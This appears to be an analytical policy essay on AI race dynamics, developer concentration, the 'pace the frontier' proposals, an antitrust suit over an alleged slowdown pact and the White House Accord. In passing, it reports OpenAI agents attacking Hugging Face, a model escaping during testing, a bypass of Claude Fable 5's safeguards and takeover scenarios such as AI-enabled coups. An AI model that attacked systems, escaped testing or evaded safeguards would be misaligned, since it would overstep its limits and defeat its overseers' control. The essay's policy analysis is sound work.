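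For example, a business needs to borrow 100. It can choose a project that returns 135 with a 98 per cent chance or one that returns 137 with a 90 per cent chance, and it repays nothing if the project fails. At 5 per cent interest, its expected profit is 29.4 from the first project and 28.8 from the second, so it chooses the safer one. At 25 per cent, the expected profits are 9.8 and 10.8, so it chooses the riskier one. The bank still prefers the higher rate, because it expects to receive 112.5 instead of 102.9. Competition that forced the rate down to 5 per cent would cut the chance of default from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

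Keeley's argument fits AI accidents that ruin only the developer responsible. Like a bank's owners, the developer's shareholders can't lose more than their stake, so large future profits give them a reason to be careful. The argument fits much less well when a catastrophe ruins every developer, as in formal models of AI races, because a careful bank usually keeps its licence when a reckless one fails.

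Boyd and De Nicolò's argument raises the possibility that higher AI prices could make customers less careful. If a competitor disappears and a model's price rises, a company using it might save money by having fewer people check its output. Nobody seems to have measured this. Banks also have supervisors who set a minimum level of capital, and AI developers have nothing comparable.

### Airlines short of money

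A leading AI developer could also be weakened for years without disappearing. The best comparison may be airlines, since economists have studied their safety in good years and bad. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 and compared each one's accidents with its operating margin the year before (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue).

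An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but the link became stronger and more certain when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. The link therefore probably doesn't exist only because good managers run airlines that are both safe and profitable.

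The link seemed strongest for smaller carriers, and there was no clear effect on accidents for the largest. Small carriers reported 4 to 8 per cent fewer incidents (dangerous events that stop short of an accident) for each extra percentage point of margin, while large carriers reported more incidents when they were more profitable. But airlines may differ in how honestly they report, and the same problem affects counts of AI incidents.

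Rose also found no rise in accident risk after the United States opened the industry to competition in 1978. Financial strain and competition are therefore separate questions, although competition can cause strain.

According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, a later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Accidents became 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent by which profits missed or beat the airline's goal. Accidents were apparently most likely when an airline was close to its goal and small savings could decide whether it got there. If AI developers behave the same way, one that is slightly behind its revenue plan might be a greater worry than one in open crisis.

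A struggling airline and a struggling AI developer can both save money by cutting precautions whose absence nobody will notice for a while. But an airline loses its own aircraft, crew and passengers in a crash, and its insurers watch it closely. Its technology is also mature and its accident records are reliable, so a decline in safety eventually shows up in those records.

Rose found only a weak link between financial trouble and safety at the largest airlines. One possible explanation Rose gives is that the Federal Aviation Administration, the airlines' safety regulator, held large carriers to its standards more tightly. If that is the reason, OpenAI or Anthropic might behave more like a small airline when short of money, because AI developers have no inspector of that kind.

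## Whether protecting today's leaders concentrates power

Most models of AI races imply that fewer developers would make the race slower and safer. A government that accepted this could keep the number down by rescuing a failing leader, allowing mergers or making it harder for new companies to enter. But that would leave a few companies in control of a technology that other businesses, and increasingly the state, depend on.

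### Why a few developers might be easier to manage

Outsiders can watch three companies more closely than twelve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier developer give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Few people can do this work, so each additional developer leaves fewer evaluators for each company.

Agreements are also easier to reach among fewer developers. Three developers form three pairs that have to trust each other, while twelve form 66, and a single holdout can give all the others a reason to back out.

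Large developers can also afford safety more easily. Suppose a thorough safety programme costs $500 million a year, whatever the developer's size. Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate, so it would spend less than 1 per cent of its revenue on the programme, while a developer with revenue of $1 billion would spend half.

A developer without close rivals may be able to afford safety but might still not pay for it, so somebody else would need the power to make it spend the money.

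### What could go wrong with only a few

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI was ready to take over the work. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the Pentagon would have had to accept its limits or force it to drop them. Competition reduced Anthropic's power over the government, but it also made the refusal less effective, which is a loss to anyone who thought Anthropic was right.

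The worst case is a seizure of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could take over a country once AI can replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup normally needs. One of the main risk factors they identify is exclusive access to the most capable systems. If several developers have comparable systems, the plotters' opponents can use AI too.

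Relying on a few models also means that one fault can affect many people. Suppose each developer's model has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing badly. If one developer serves everyone, there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone is affected at once. If ten developers each serve a tenth of the market and their faults are independent, a simultaneous failure is practically impossible, but the chance that at least one of them fails is nearly 10 per cent. So ten developers are better than one if the harm depends on how many customers a failure reaches, but worse if a single failure anywhere could be catastrophic. Having ten offers no protection if they all use the same flawed methods, because their faults are then no longer independent.

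Outside scrutiny would probably also suffer if only one frontier developer remained. When researchers at Amazon found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic defended itself by running the same tests on models from OpenAI and Moonshot. With a single developer, there would be no comparable model to test, and employees who criticised the company would have nowhere else to do the same work.

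### One national project

Some people would go further and merge the American or Western developers into a single project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028, and he thought it should. He argued that start-ups could not protect their secrets from foreign spies, that such a powerful technology needed a chain of command, and that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work. Later that year the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

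In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that merging Western AGI projects into one would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate far too much power in one organisation. They argued that a merger would end the race among Western companies, but the race with China would continue and might speed up. A single project might be easier to guard, but it would also attract more determined spies.

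Foreign governments might also intervene. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be impossible to hide and that rivals could sabotage it to stop the United States from gaining lasting dominance.

A single project might not use its lead to improve safety either, since the commission wanted the programme so that the United States would reach AGI first.

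### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026 the dispute moved from hypothetical mergers to a proposal by Amodei, the head of a leading developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the 12th, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

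He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government support where the law required it. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

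Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis all expressed support the same day, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella did so later, but they did not all support the same thing. Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI, while Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back what they built, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would protect the public from a dangerous product but not from a model that escapes during testing, as one did in July.

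On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and hold back models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work.

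Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A developer acting alone has reason to wait less than the 60 to 90 days the law proposes. The median stay at the top of Epoch's index is 78 days, so a developer that waited as long as the law proposes, while its rivals didn't, could expect one of them to overtake it. A 14-day wait makes that much less likely.

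Some critics think even the proposed law is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race for capability as well as for safety, and considers the company's safety standards far too low to make that a good trade-off.

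### Whether a slowdown locks in the leaders

Smaller companies made the opposite complaint. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR that a privately agreed blanket slowdown would preserve the lead of the few companies that already have the most chips, money and customers. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, said people should be sceptical of any company that asks for regulation protecting its own position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that rivals that can't compete by making a better product end up selling themselves to the leader or closing.

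How far they are right depends on who has to slow down. If everybody stops where they are, a company six months behind stays six months behind. If only the leaders slow, to half their present pace, a follower that keeps its current speed would catch up in a year. Diario TI says Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, which is much closer to the second case.

Part of the objection still holds, however. A follower that catches up has to obey the same limits as the leaders, so it can match their models but can't win customers with a clearly better one. The advantage then goes to the companies with the most users and the best-known products. The leaders would also have had a year to sign up more customers while their rivals were catching up.

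Commercial motives make the proposal easy to distrust. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. Cheap Chinese open-weight models were also undercutting American developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, thinks the companies are worried about both safety and sales. In the same article, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting them form a "safety cartel".

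A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Karpf's better point is that the industry should not set its own pace or police itself, though he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. Amodei has moved towards that position and now says self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Frosst's objection to a private agreement is weaker against a law that Congress debates in public, although the leading companies can afford the most lobbyists.

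### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the United States. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the newer name of xAI) illegally agreed to slow down, and that this makes the subscriptions worth less.

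According to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs rely mainly on the executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

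The plaintiffs object only to rival companies agreeing among themselves how cautious to be. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies determine its safety. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't mind the companies asking the government for regulation.

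Proving an agreement will be hard. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself, even to get a case past its early stages. Supporting an idea in public is also not the same as promising to carry it out. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days of one another in November, which doesn't look like a conspiracy to hold back. But the plaintiffs can cite *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, in which Umoh reports that Altman suggested in an interview that leading companies were discussing collective action.

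SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed both attempts in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have decided whether the four plaintiffs may represent other subscribers, or whether the companies agreed to anything.

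The companies can take some encouragement from a related case. ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by requiring it to use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge kept their claims out of arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

### Where a pact on pace would fall in antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the justification, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm an agreement does to competition against its benefits.

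No court has ruled on a pact to slow AI, but older cases suggest how different forms of cooperation would fare.

| What developers might do | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Tell each other about dangerous faults | Rule of reason, and usually lawful |
| Adopt the same safety test before release | Rule of reason, and lawful if the test is fair to outsiders |
| Agree that nobody will train a stronger model for a year | Close to an agreement on output, and hard to defend |
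| Ask Congress together for a limit on pace | Protected as petitioning the government |
| Obey a limit that Congress has set | Lawful, because they are following the law |

Companies that use safety standards to shut out competitors risk antitrust liability. In 1980, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep a plastic alternative out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Frontier developers might face a similar claim if they wrote a safety test that open-weight models could never pass.

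Antitrust law gives joint research some special protection. The Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standards work by the rule of reason, as Gan notes, and ventures that notify the government in advance risk paying only actual damages instead of triple. But the law that provides this protection excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research. Developers could therefore use it to study safety together, but probably not to agree to do less capability research.

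The closest precedent for an agreement among AI developers to slow down is a case from the car industry. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. A court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because they would be delaying a technology they consider dangerous, whereas the carmakers delayed one that protected the public.

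But it might not be allowed to act on that sympathy. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, because a defendant can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would have to make a very similar claim about their race. An agreement that every model must take a shared test would be easier to defend than an agreement on a shared release schedule, even if the test delayed everyone by just as long.

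According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions, and Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Both can be right, because the companies can admit evaluators or share test results without an exemption but would probably need one for a limit on pace. The waiver would have to come from Congress to be of much use, since a Justice Department promise not to prosecute would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

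### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised four layers of protection: internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

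The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, leaves the pace of development to each company and doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that this may raise antitrust concerns. Cohere and Perplexity did not sign, so the leading companies could be writing standards that smaller ones will later have to meet.

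Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race because each developer still gains just as much by going faster. The audits might lead developers to put more computing power into safety, but going faster would then have smaller downsides for them, so in the model they do more capability research too.

| Share of computing power for safety | Share for capability research when three developers race | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability under a common rule on pace |
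| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

If the audits made safety research more productive rather than increasing the amount of it, developers would again speed up, which would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit.

Gan is convincing about incentives but may be too pessimistic about what audits can do. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, so a check can delay a model even when nobody has limited the pace. An auditor could have the same effect by finding a serious fault that the company missed. But the company would have to act on the report, and the Accord sets no penalty for ignoring one.

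### Four ways to avoid both dangers

A policy that slowed the race by entrenching a few leaders would replace the danger of racing with the danger of concentrated power. The table compares four policies meant to avoid this.

| Policy | Effect on the pace | Effect on the leaders' power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audit | Small, unless the auditor can stop a model | Small |
| Break-up with safety duties | Probably faster | Weakens them |
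| A public developer | Depends on the government's aims | Moves some of it to the state |
| A common rule with room for entrants | Slower | Depends on who writes the rule |

**Outside audit** is the easiest to introduce, because several leading developers have already agreed to it. Its main weakness is that a company can choose a lenient auditor. Embedded evaluators also lack the authority of the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to, who work for the state and can order a bank to change. A developer can dismiss evaluators it has invited in. A regulator could fix much of this by assigning the auditors and paying them from a levy on all frontier developers.

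A **break-up** would weaken a dominant developer, and the court could require each part to keep the same safeguards. But it would also add a competitor, and in Gan's model going from three developers to four makes the race faster. Break-up cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge decided on remedies only in September 2025, without breaking the company up. If a case against an AI developer took that long, the developer might no longer lead by the time it was broken up. Von Thun suggests a gentler approach, in which competition rules and interoperability requirements make it easier for customers to change supplier. That would help entrants, but it would also help customers who want a model that refuses less.

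A **public developer** could put safety ahead of profit and give universities and small companies access to a frontier model. It would need many chips to keep up, and private developers might respond by speeding up their own work. More seriously, it would be only as careful as the government running it. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Under a president with that view, a public developer might well be less cautious than the private ones, and it would answer to the same people who command the army. Several countries could own it jointly, but they would first have to agree on where to put it and who could use it.

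A **common rule** is the only one of the four that acts directly on speed. It could leave room for entrants by applying only to models above a certain level of capability, whoever built them. Amodei's proposed law is roughly like this, although he hasn't said where the thresholds should be. If the thresholds stayed fixed, newcomers could catch up while the leaders waited, but if the regulator raised them every time the leaders passed a test, the leaders would stay ahead.

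The best argument against a common rule is that it gives officials the power to decide who may build the most capable AI. The sudden order against Claude Fable 5 and a federal judge's finding that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic are reasons to worry about that power. Officials who issue licenses could punish a company in the same way and call it a safety decision. Published thresholds, written reasons and quick court appeals would make that harder, but a developer that won its appeal after three months could already have lost its lead.
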